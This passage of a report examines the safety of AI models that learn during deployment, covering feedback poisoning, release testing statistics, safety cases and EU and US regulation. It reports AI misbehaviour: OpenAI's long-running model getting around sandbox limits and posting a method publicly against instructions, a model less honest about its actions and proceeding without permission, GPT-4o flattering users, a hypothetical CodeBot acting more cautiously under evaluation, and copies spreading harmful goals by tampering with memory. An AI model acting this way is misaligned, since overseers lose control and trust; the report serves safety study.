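A fixed reference also limits useful learning, because the penalty applies to new skills as well as bad habits. El and Zou cite a study in which such a penalty reduced emergent misalignment but hurt performance. Subramani and colleagues expect most AI companies to avoid releasing agents whose weights can drift without limit, especially if readable notes are good enough for office work. They worry that this could change if developers of open models release unrestricted agents that work much better. They also think the hardest research may need unrestricted updates, in which case companies might use such agents mainly in-house.

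A penalty or cap on average drift would also do little to reveal a change that affects only a few people. If a model behaves differently in 2% of conversations, the other 98% keep the average low. A developer would have to look for the largest changes and find out which users they affect.

### Users who corrupt the feedback

Some users may give misleading feedback on purpose. Williams and colleagues list this as one reason that feedback can encourage harmful behaviour, alongside users' liking for agreement, short-term focus and inability to see everything a model does. Han and colleagues describe the feedback in their live system as occasionally adversarial.

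Learning after release makes this kind of interference harder to screen out. When a customer uploads a data set for fine-tuning, the provider can inspect all of it before training starts. Subramani and colleagues note that someone could instead show a learning agent one example at a time, each of which looks harmless by itself. For the same reason, a developer that left dangerous material out of the original training data could not be sure the agent would never learn it.

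Developers can limit how much any one source contributes. Nie and colleagues capped each character's share of the training conversations at 3% so that popular characters wouldn't dominate, and a cap on each account would similarly restrict a malicious user. Differential privacy would also help, because limiting what one customer's data can reveal also limits how much that customer can change the model. Both defences are weaker against a group that controls many accounts. Developers can also give more weight to evidence that is hard to fake, such as passed tests, than to ratings. It is not publicly known how often people try to corrupt feedback to live language models, or how often they succeed.

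### Habits that pass between copies

When copies of a model share what they learn, one copy's bad habit can spread to the others. Simple versions of this already happen. The agents in Hu and colleagues' tests sometimes applied one user's preferences to another, and many of the stored notes that Zhao and colleagues inspected contained harmful advice.

Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes a more serious problem, in which a model starts out with mostly harmless aims and acquires dangerous ones during deployment. The aims might first appear in a single copy, perhaps during an unusually ambitious task that no test had covered. That copy could influence others through shared code or online posts. A more capable one might start unauthorised copies of itself, then tamper with memory files or the servers that run the model. Shared weight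 updates would give the aims another way to spread. Redwood argues that long-term goals are especially likely to spread, because a copy that has one benefits when other copies adopt it.

Redwood's main real example is a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. Redwood presents this as a trait that spread through material online. The episode shows that one output can affect later ones without a weight update, but not that a model planned to spread a goal. Redwood considered the dangerous version quite unlikely with the models available when it wrote, because they weren't reliable or stealthy enough and planned poorly over long periods. It expected those obstacles to weaken.

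Subramani and colleagues add that a model's reflections matter more when it has persistent memory. An agent may find that its instructions conflict, for instance when it can't help a user without hiding something from them, and settle on a general rule. If other copies share its memory, they may adopt the rule too. Subramani and colleagues expect that agents will sometimes revise their basic aims in this way, but acknowledge that other researchers disagree and that the revised aims could be better than the originals.

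As a safeguard, they prefer to keep memories in plain language, so that people and monitoring software can read them and delete anything worrying. If the weights must change too, the system could withhold each update until a monitor has approved the output behind it. However, an agent can copy readable notes far more easily than it can steal its weights. The notes also might not reveal everything. Subramani and colleagues mention subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another's output even though the text doesn't appear to express it. Redwood thinks traits could pass between copies through shared text in a similar way, but expects any seriously harmful behaviour that resulted to be noticeable.

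Redwood Research wants AI companies to cover this danger in their risk reports. Of the reports it reviewed, only the one for Anthropic's Claude Mythos explicitly discussed misalignment spreading during deployment. The reports for Google's Gemini 3.1, xAI's Grok 4.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark did not. Redwood largely agreed with Anthropic's analysis, but noted that the report's overall risk assessment never referred back to it. Redwood asks Anthropic to treat spread between copies as a separate risk, and to assess whether a model's aims stay stable throughout deployment instead of assuming they do.

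## Testing, releasing and reversing learned updates

Bad behavior that a model learns in training can harm customers only after the developer releases the new version. The developer can test an update first, try it on a few users, and go back to the old version if something goes wrong. These safeguards work less well for a model that learns every day, because measuring a rare failure can take longer than producing a new version.

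### One update on its way to customers

Suppose a coding agent learns from a day of customers' sessions. It gets slightly better at fixing bugs, but it also learns to tidy up more thoroughly, and occasionally it deletes a file the customer needed. The update raises the rate of these deletions from one in 10,000 sessions to two in 10,000.

The developer starts by filtering the sessions. A filter can remove private data, abusive requests and sessions in which the customer complained about a missing file. It would probably keep the sessions in which the agent cleared away clutter and the customer was pleased, and the agent may have learned the habit of deleting files from those. During training, the developer can watch the reward, the length of responses and the drift from a reference model. These measurements would reveal a collapse, but one extra deletion in 10,000 sessions would hardly change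 their averages.

The new version then goes through regression tests, a fixed set of tasks that show whether it can still do what earlier versions could. Cursor runs such tests before each release of Composer. They are good at catching broad damage, such as losing the ability to use a programming language, but they often miss rare failures. An agent that deletes a needed file in 2 of every 10,000 sessions has only an 18% chance of doing so during 1,000 test tasks. Even then, the tests catch the deletion only if someone thought to check for missing files.

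In silent running, the new version receives live requests alongside the old one, but customers see only the old version's work. This suits autocomplete, because the developer can compare the hidden suggestion with what the programmer went on to type. Agents are harder to test this way, because two of them running commands on the customer's computer would interfere with each other. The developer can instead prompt the new version for its next action at each point in the old version's session. This might reveal that the new version would delete something, but it covers only situations that the old version's choices led to.

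A canary release first serves the new version to a small share of users, who are exposed to its mistakes. Crashes and common annoyances show up within hours, but failures that are rare or take time to appear probably won't. After full release, monitoring covers many more sessions and can find rarer faults, but by then every customer is exposed to them. If monitoring finds a fault, the developer can still roll back to an earlier checkpoint.

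### How many sessions it takes to notice

To tell whether the new version fails more often, the developer needs roughly this many sessions with each version:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the old and new failure rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the two versions are equally good (5% significance), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (80% power). With rates of 1 and 2 per 10,000, n is about 235,000. The two groups would contain about 24 and 47 failures on average, which is just enough to distinguish a doubling from chance.

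| Rise in the failure rate | Sessions needed with each version | Time needed at 90,000 sessions a day, split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 per 10,000 | 23,500 | Half a day |
| 1 to 2 per 10,000 | 235,000 | 5 days |
| 1 to 2 per 100,000 | 2.35 million | 52 days |

These figures hold only if the developer learns of every failure. If only one customer in ten reports a missing file, the recorded rates fall to 1 and 2 per 100,000, and the test takes 52 days instead of 5.

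A canary release protects customers by sending only a small share of traffic to the new version, but this slows the test further. With 5% of the traffic, the new version needs only about 161,000 sessions, because the developer can measure the old version's rate more precisely on the other 95%. Collecting those sessions still takes 36 days. On a five-hour cycle like Composer's, the developer would have produced more than 170 more versions by then. Even if the new version received all the traffic for five hours, it would delete needed files in about four sessions, compared with two for the old version.

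Another problem is that some harm appears late. If customers take a week to discover the missing files, a model updated every five hours will have gone through over 30 more checkpoints by then, each trained from the one before.

A developer that suspects a particular failure can test for it directly. Suppose it builds test tasks with many files that look unnecessary, and the old version deletes a needed file in 10% of attempts while the new one does so in 20%. About 200 attempts with each version are enough to detect the difference.

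### Tests built from failures

OpenAI used this approach on a model designed to work alone for very long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), a limited group of staff used the model under monitoring, and it behaved in ways that pre-deployment tests hadn't captured. Earlier models usually gave up when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying to get around them. OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long attempts, and added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause a session. A control that approves one action at a time can miss a series of acceptable steps that leads to an unacceptable result.

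Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI rated the ones they missed as low severity. That rating seems too lenient in at least one case, where the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on a shared computing system. The command did no damage only because it timed out. OpenAI acknowledges that replays are imperfect evidence, because the model acts partly at random and the reconstructed environment doesn't match the original exactly.

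OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it began restoring access. But a clean record in limited use can't rule out rare failures. If a developer sees no failures in n sessions, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 3,000 sessions without a failure, for example, the rate could still be about one in 1,000.

### Losses too small to stop a release

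Comparing a new version with its predecessor works when the new one is much worse. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects. OpenAI's head of safety systems told the *Wall Street Journal* that the newer model was less honest about what it had done and more likely to continue without asking permission (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*).

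Small losses can pass the same comparison every time and add up. Suppose a model passes 80% of 1,000 regression tests. Luck alone can produce a difference of about 3.5 percentage points between two equally good versions. A developer that blocks only statistically significant declines will therefore almost always release a version that is 0.2 points worse. If 30 versions in a row each lose 0.2 points, the pass rate falls to 74%, which takes just over six days with a new version every five hours.

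If the developer instead compares every version with one fixed reference, the small differences between versions add up to one it can detect. A test of the thirtieth version against the original would detect the six-point loss about 90% of the time. This requires little extra testing because the developer can reuse the reference's results. It should test the reference several times, though, since one lucky score would make all later versions look worse than they are. It will also have to replace the reference eventually, as customers' work changes and old tests become irrelevant. Any losses up to that point become part of the new standard unless somebody keeps a record of them.

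Frequent testing also produces frequent false alarms. A developer that tracks 20 measures, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, will get about one false alarm per release. With a release every five hours, that is about 34 a week. Requiring stronger evidence before stopping a release would reduce false alarms but cause the developer to miss more of the real losses. Repeating a failed test on fresh tasks is safer, though it takes time and computing power.

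### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. The update had gone through most of the usual stages before release. OpenAI explained what went wrong in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and in a longer account published on 2 May.

The longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company usually tested many small changes separately and then combined them in one model. This update included changes to how OpenAI used feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says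 that the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI reviewed the combined model in four ways:

- **Test sets** covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results were generally good.
- **Safety tests** could block a release, but mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
- **A/B tests** gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it.
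- **Expert testers** spent time talking to it. Some said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style.

OpenAI released the model on the basis of good measurements, despite a few people's unease. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was flattering people and also validating their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. That night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. This change quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday, OpenAI began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* quotes a post of 29 April by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,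 saying that the rollback was complete for free users but not yet for paying ones.

A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, even though OpenAI could have collected 235,000 sessions very quickly from ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users. The test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also used to train the update. The testers' impressions were a more independent check.

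OpenAI said afterwards that behavioural problems, including those involving deception and personality, could in future block a release even when the measurements looked good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to give hands-on testing more weight. It also planned an opt-in trial stage for some releases. OpenAI hadn't announced this update in advance because it had considered the change subtle, and it promised to explain even small updates and their known limitations.

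Some of these remedies take time. Testers need a while to notice that a model feels wrong, and OpenAI also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which nobody can measure on the day of a release. If OpenAI had updated GPT-4o every five hours, it would have released about 19 more versions between the start of the rollout on Thursday and the start of the reversal on Monday.

### What a rollback leaves behind

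Returning to an old checkpoint changes what the model does next, but it can't undo what the newer version has already done. For example, OpenAI's long-running model found a better training method while working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post results only to OpenAI's internal Slack, but it got around its sandbox's restrictions and submitted the method to the contest's public GitHub page. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries cite it, including one that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 submitted while another company was evaluating the model. This leak happened to help other people's research, but a leaked password or a customer's code would have been just as impossible to recall.

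Notes in external memory also remain when a developer restores old weights. OpenAI saw that users' stored memories made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence that they did so broadly. If a sycophantic model records that a user's business plan is excellent, the restored model will still read that note.

The faulty version's sessions also remain in the logs, often with good ratings. Using them to train the next update could teach the habit again. To prevent this, the developer has to record which version produced each session and exclude the faulty version's sessions, or at least score them again.

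Reverting weights and deleting a memory entry require different information and have different side effects:

| | Reverting the weights | Deleting a memory entry |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer needs to know | Roughly when the fault began | Which entry caused it |
| What the model loses | Everything it has learned since that checkpoint | One lesson |
| Who is affected | Everyone who uses the shared model | Everyone who uses that memory |
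| What may remain | Stored notes, logged sessions and completed work | Copies, merged notes and work based on the entry |

If a fault takes a week to appear, restoring the last good checkpoint discards a week of useful lessons from every customer. The developer could instead retrain from that checkpoint without the sessions that caused the fault. But later sessions came from versions that already had the fault, so removing only the sessions that caused it may not be enough.

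Deleting a note is more precise, provided somebody can find it. If nobody can, the developer can restore the whole memory to an earlier date, but this also discards the good notes made since then. Old weights may also work poorly with new notes. For example, a note might contain advice to use a tool that only the newer model can use properly, so it makes sense to save matching snapshots of the weights and the memory.

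### Safety cases before training

After the incidents of 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring more evidence before training, as well as before release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Safety-critical industries already use safety cases, but OpenAI called full ones an aspiration because it doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

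In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Bu Shuqing describes the proposed procedure. Someone outside the group that wrote the case writes a dissent that looks for weaknesses, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. If a new problem, such as a security hole, could invalidate the case, OpenAI has to activate a plan to pause all related runs. The guidelines cover RL training but not the use of models inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

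Applying such a rule to daily updates from customers' work requires inference. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) counts fine-tuning as part of development, and a daily weight update is a kind of fine-tuning. If three leaders each spent an hour on every update, daily updates would take a combined 21 hours a week, and a five-hour cycle would take about 100. Each update would also need a dissent and a reply, and nobody would keep doing all this carefully for long.

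A developer would more plausibly write one case for the whole updating process. The case would specify which sessions the trainer may use, how far a version may differ from a fixed reference, which tests it must pass and how many customers may receive it before delayed results arrive. Updates within those limits would go ahead without further approval, and people would review the rest. The developer would also need evidence that the process catches bad updates. It could get some by training known faults into test versions and counting how many the process misses.

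The limits would still need regular review, because the customers' work changes. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that engineers normally establish safety for stated operating conditions and continue that work until the system is retired. A safety case for an agent that fixes Python code wouldn't cover the same agent once customers start asking it to manage their servers.

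Automatic monitoring could keep up with frequent updates. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Human investigations take far longer. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, is placing a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, partly to assess whether training has encouraged models to work against their developers. A model updated every five hours would go through nearly 600 versions in that time, so the team could examine only a sample of the versions, along with the process that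 produced them.

OpenAI's newer rules would make a fast cycle even harder. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that it now uses safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before it reaches customers. It also considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. An agent that learns from deployment makes its attempts on customers' computers, often with internet access. A developer could still follow the rule by deploying only a reviewed version and training the next one offline from the records. But the next version would need its own review before it could work for anyone, so the cycle could run no faster than the reviews.

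In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) doubts that the reviews would be worth much. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, and that commercial pressure would turn the cases into a formality. Daily updates would probably make this worse, because reviewers who have approved a hundred harmless versions have little reason to expect trouble from the next.

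People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reports the views of David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities and has since left. He argues that the company's general approach of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards as problems appear is no longer sufficient, and that laboratories should run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports. OpenAI drew the opposite lesson from its long-running model, because it found the model's failures only through use. However, that use was limited to its own staff, and OpenAI stopped it while fixing the failures. A developer could apply the same caution to learning from deployment by letting an autocomplete model update every few hours but making an agent with access to customers' servers wait weeks for a review.

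## Safety evaluation and regulation when the model keeps changing

Safety testers usually examine one saved version of a model, and everyone relies on their results until the next version appears. This makes sense only if the tested model is the one people use. If z is the internal state that shapes a system's responses, a release test assumes that

z(user, time) = z₀, for every user, from release until the next version

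where z₀ is the state that the testers examined. Pacchiardi and colleagues call this temporal and user invariance. The assumption was never exact. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's behaviour overnight by editing its system prompt, for example. But continual learning weakens it much further.

In-context learning breaks the assumption only within a session. A long conversation can make a model less likely to refuse requests, but testers can hold long conversations too, and the next session starts from z₀. Stored memories last longer and differ between users. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that testers could fill a memory with as much synthetic text as a real one holds, but would struggle to reproduce months of events in which each led to the next.

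After a weight update, even a copy with an empty memory differs from the model that testers examined. If all customers share the weights, they at least move to each new version together. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, the legal scholar Wilf-Townsend (2025) expects there to be at least as many models as users if each customer's copy learns separately.

Monitoring after release doesn't fully solve this, because developers tune their monitors on the released version. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that such a monitor may raise false alarms about requests the system has since learned to handle and miss faults it has since developed.

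### Six months of a coding assistant

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, which updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its work. Before release, evaluators find that it refuses to write malware, gives limited help with known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. Over the next six months, its knowledge, refusals and behaviour under test all change.

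CodeBot learns more about exploiting vulnerabilities than it knew when evaluators tested it, because security researchers discuss them with it for legitimate reasons. Its refusals also weaken, because some users respond to them by saying they are security professionals. Most are telling the truth and are pleased when CodeBot then helps, but an attacker who makes the same claim is just as pleased. Training that rewards user satisfaction therefore rewards CodeBot for helping either one, and it learns to give in when people push back.

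CodeBot may also learn to recognise evaluators' formal, systematic questions and to answer them more cautiously than ordinary requests, though it isn't obvious what would reward this. A similar gap could appear even if CodeBot doesn't recognise tests. If the updates come from casual requests, they may change its behaviour most on casual requests and least on the formal ones in the test set.

Of the three changes, the loss of refusals has the most evidence from real systems, since Han and colleagues' model of users' heart reactions sometimes penalised valid refusals. The scenario also leaves out the tests that a careful developer would run between updates, which Cursor does run. Repeating the malware test would reveal a large loss of refusals, but the developer would also have to test casual requests to find a difference between those and formal ones.

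If CodeBot keeps learning while it is tested, the tests become part of its training and it may learn to pass them. A developer can avoid this by testing a copy with learning switched off.

### Testing simulated histories

Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that nobody can fully test a general-purpose system after every change, particularly if it learns separately for each user. They propose studying how it might change. They describe a system by its behavioural profile, which combines its capabilities with its propensities, such as how readily it refuses. Evaluators would first map the profiles that the system can reach, then forecast where a particular deployed copy is heading. For CodeBot, this might work as follows:

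1. Evaluators make many copies of the released version and give each a simulated history, such as six months at a security firm. They can script the requests, use simulated users who react to CodeBot's answers, or let CodeBot choose its next task.
2. At regular intervals, they pause learning, test each copy and record its profile.
3. They train a monitor on these records to predict a copy's later profile from its current state and the interactions that follow.
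4. After release, the monitor estimates how likely a real copy is to develop a dangerous profile, so that the developer can intervene early.

There is little evidence yet that this proposal works. The closest example that Pacchiardi and colleagues cite is a statistical model that predicted how a language model's behaviour would change as evidence accumulated in its context window. Predicting the effects of months of weight updates would be much harder.

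Running these histories could also be expensive. Six months contain about 120 working days, so a history with ten tasks a day has 1,200 tasks. At $10 a task, 100 histories would cost $1.2 million, not counting the tests along the way. Even if none of the 100 histories went wrong, the true failure rate could still be about 3%. A model that learns from all its customers at once would need histories that include all their work.

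The simulated users may be the weakest part, because much of the argument for learning from deployment is that people are hard to simulate. A developer that could simulate six months of realistic customers would have less need to learn from real ones.

### Why the forecasts might fail

Pacchiardi and colleagues discuss two problems from the mathematics of dynamical systems. The first is chaos, in which tiny differences grow until prediction becomes impossible. If d(0) is the initial difference between two copies, then for a while

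d(t) ≈ d(0) · e^(λt)

where a positive λ, called a Lyapunov exponent, means that the difference grows. Suppose it doubles every week, and a forecast becomes useless once an error in measuring the starting state has grown a hundredfold. The forecast lasts 6.6 weeks. Measuring the starting state ten times more accurately adds only 3.3 weeks.

The second problem is that a system may have several attractors, which are patterns of behaviour that it settles into and rarely leaves. Every history that evaluators simulate could lead to a harmless pattern, while an unusual sequence of requests leads to a dangerous one. Users can make a pattern harder to leave, for instance by rewarding answers typical of it. An attacker can also search for a sequence that the evaluators missed.

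Nobody has established how serious either problem is for real learning systems. A single pair of diverging histories can reveal chaos, but we can't rule it out elsewhere, however many well-behaved histories we observe.

Developers might be able to design systems that are easier to predict. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest update rules that shrink differences between copies of a system, limits on how much experience a system accumulates, and automatic pauses or rollbacks when forecasts become unreliable. They also discuss curiosity, which would expose more of a system's possible behaviour but make it more sensitive to small differences, and avoiding surprises, which would make it steadier but could trap it in one pattern. Shrinking differences would also have a drawback, because if two copies with different pasts become alike once they receive the same work, each has lost some of what it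 learned earlier.

The paper also answers five objections:

- **Unpredictability may be unavoidable.** Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that only experiments can settle this.
- **Developers already can't test every agent, because users build new ones around existing models.** They agree, and see their method as part of the solution.
- **Output filters may be enough.** They expect filters to keep blocking clearly harmful text, but to miss some newly learned behaviour or catch it too late.
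- **Evaluators already fine-tune and attack models to discover what they might do.** They reply that this ignores the particular experiences a deployed system will have.
- **Older learning systems could take a full set of tests after each step.** They consider this impossible for a general-purpose system that learns separately for each user.

The last reply is less convincing for a single shared model. Cursor already tests every new version of Composer, although its tests can't cover everything that customers might ask for.

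### Drift limits, logs and retests

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests several controls that a regulator could require, none of them fully developed. The main ones catch different problems:

| Control | How it could work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Drift limit | Learning pauses when the model has moved a set distance from the tested version | A small average change can hide a large one for a few users |
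| Update log | The developer records what the model learned from and when | It helps explain harm but doesn't prevent it, and may contain customers' data |
| Triggered retest | Testing restarts after a set number of updates or a measured change | Someone has to know which changes matter |
| Separate components | Updates can't alter the parts responsible for safe behaviour | In current models, the same weights support both safety and other abilities |

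A drift limit could apply to changes in the model's weights or in its responses. Weights are easier to compare, but responses are more directly relevant to safety. A log makes drift limits and retests more useful because it helps the developer find the experience that caused a change.

Test results could also come with an expiry date. Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous test requests, the lowest acceptable rate is 95%, and past updates have each lowered the rate by at most 0.05 percentage points. The rate should then stay at or above 95% for 80 updates, or nearly 17 days on a five-hour cycle. But if one update can cause a sudden change, this calculation fails and the developer needs to run a test on every version.

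Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, might eventually provide such a test. If researchers knew which internal features produced refusals, they could check those features after every batch of updates and perhaps detect a problem before the model's behaviour visibly changed. But current methods mostly describe a model at one moment and can't yet reliably track its features as it learns.

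### Europe's rule on changes fixed in advance

The EU's AI Act has a rule for systems that continue to learn, but it applies only to high-risk systems, such as tools for screening job applicants and safety components in some products. Their providers must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, and must normally repeat it after a substantial modification. Paragraph 4 of *Article 43* exempts changes to a learning system that the provider determined at the first assessment and documented. *Recital 128* adds that the provider must also have assessed those changes then.

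If a hiring tool retrains every night on employers' decisions, its provider could specify which data it will learn from, how accurate it must remain and how far its error rates may differ between groups of applicants. The tool would legally remain the same system after an update within those limits, but an update outside them could make it a new system that needs another assessment. Article 15 also requires providers to reduce the risk that a learning system's biased outputs influence its later inputs, which could happen if the tool's rankings shaped the hiring decisions it learned from.

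The exception depends heavily on how the provider writes the first assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a European regulation think tank, observes that providers can choose a broad or narrow scope. Providers also assess themselves for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring, so they could set generous limits without an outside body approving them beforehand. But a general-purpose agent is supposed to become better at roughly whatever customers ask, which would be very hard to assess in advance.

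An approved change to one system can still make another perform worse. In CERRE's hypothetical hospital, one system estimates patients' surgical risk and another uses that estimate to decide when to alert staff after an operation. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients and stays within its approved plan. The second system now receives scores unlike those it was tested on and may become less reliable, even though nobody has changed it.

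A series of small updates could also add up to a large change. CERRE wants routine changes to remain exempt, but suggests periodically checking their combined effect. Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a generous exemption, were among the members that gave support or input to the paper's series. The periodic check would limit that benefit, although CERRE says regulators should weigh the check against the extra work it would create.

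It is also unclear how the Act treats trying out an update on a few customers. The Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. CERRE says that an A/B test within an existing high-risk service could count either as development of the new version or as deployment of a modified system.

Most of these requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment and education, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the original general date as 2 August 2026. The postponement doesn't name the part of the Act that contains Article 43, but there is little to assess until the requirements take effect. The exception for learning systems remains in place.

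Systems on the market before the relevant date do not have to meet the new requirements unless their design changes significantly. It is unclear whether months of weight updates would count as such a change. A provider may therefore have a reason to release a learning system before that date.

### When the model has no single purpose

A general coding model would normally come under different rules. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally apply to models that can generate language and took more than 10²³ computing operations to train. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the EU AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and its provider must evaluate it, reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattacks. The guidelines explain how the Commission will enforce the Act, but they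 don't bind providers.

*EU AI Act unpacked 27*, by the law firm Freshfields, explains that the European Commission treats a model as the same one throughout its development and use unless another company significantly modifies it. A model that its own provider updates daily would therefore still count as the same model. The provider's duties extend to modifications after release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. This suits continual learning better than a rule that requires action only when a new model appears, but it doesn't by itself determine how often to repeat a test.

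If another company updates the model, the result may count as a new model. Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, reports that the guidelines generally presume a significant change when the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. A daily update on 5 billion tokens takes about 10²¹ operations if the model uses 32 billion weights for each token. If the original training took 10²⁵ operations, it would take more than 3,000 of these updates, or about nine years, to reach a third, even if regulators added them together. But a few updates could weaken a model's refusals.

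The high-risk rules apply again if a company uses the general model to build a hiring tool. That company becomes the tool's provider, and its own assessment would have to account in advance for updates that another company may make to the underlying model every day. CERRE adds that a general-purpose system usually has no earlier conformity assessment to serve as a baseline. An agent might even start ranking job applicants as part of a larger task when nobody deployed it for hiring.

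The amended Act requires the original provider to share documentation, known limitations and some technical access with a company that turns its system into a high-risk one, unless the provider has clearly ruled out such use. A separate rule requires suppliers of high-risk systems to agree in writing on the help they will give. CERRE says it is unclear how the two rules interact.

### Medical devices and California's frontier law

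The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also lets manufacturers get some changes to a medical device authorised in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and how it will manage their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. A general-purpose model isn't normally a medical device, but a diagnostic tool built on one might be. The authorisation would cover daily updates to that tool only if they stayed within the plan. A plan to recalibrate a risk score using data from new patients is easier to test in advance than a plan to learn from everything doctors ask.

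Vokinger, Feuerriegel and Kesselheim, outside researchers cited by Pacchiardi and colleagues, argue that such devices should also be monitored after approval and given standardised tests while they learn.

California's SB 53 covers frontier models, which it defines by the computing power used to train them. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The law sets no numerical threshold for a substantial modification. A daily update would probably not qualify when compared with the previous day's version, but after a hundred updates the model might differ substantially from the one in the last report. The duty to report again could therefore depend on which earlier version the model is compared with.

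Wilf-Townsend sees a wider problem with using training compute to decide which models to regulate, since a model may gain dangerous abilities after release. He also worries about who would be responsible for harm caused by what a model learns in use. In his example, a developer trains its model not to discriminate, a software company adapts it for insurance, and an insurance agent's everyday use gradually teaches it to discriminate illegally. The agent caused the change unintentionally, while the developer knows far more about how to prevent it.

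This problem is most serious when customers control their own copies of a model that keeps learning. With a shared model like Composer, the developer still chooses the training data, reward and release schedule. Wilf-Townsend thinks continual learning could weaken laws that regulate companies' practices rather than particular models, because important changes would happen after development. But if the developer also runs the updates, such laws may suit continual learning well, because a regulator could examine the updating process instead of trying to approve every version.

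### Whether current practice is good enough

Current practice may still be largely adequate for the systems most people use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative acknowledged in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models and was probably far off. Most lasting adaptation still uses readable text, so a filter can check what an agent has retained as well as what it has seen. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* expresses cautious optimism that ordinary behavioural tests will suffice for agents that learn through text and can't drift far from the tested version.

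According to the essay, if companies keep their least restricted learning agents in-house, they will probably release tested snapshots to the public. Each snapshot would replace the last, and how often new ones came out would depend on how quickly they could be tested. The public would use a fixed model for weeks at a time, which is close to the situation current tests are designed for.

This defence of current practice is reasonable where text memories are short and the release schedule depends on testing. It is weaker for an agent that has collected a year of notes about one company, since its testers have never seen anything like that memory. Composer's five-hour cycle is also too short for a thorough safety review of every version. If companies keep unrestricted agents in-house, the risk moves inside those companies. CERRE notes that the EU's exemption for internal models doesn't cover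 those with systemic risk, so using a frontier model only in-house would not by itself exempt its developer from the Act.
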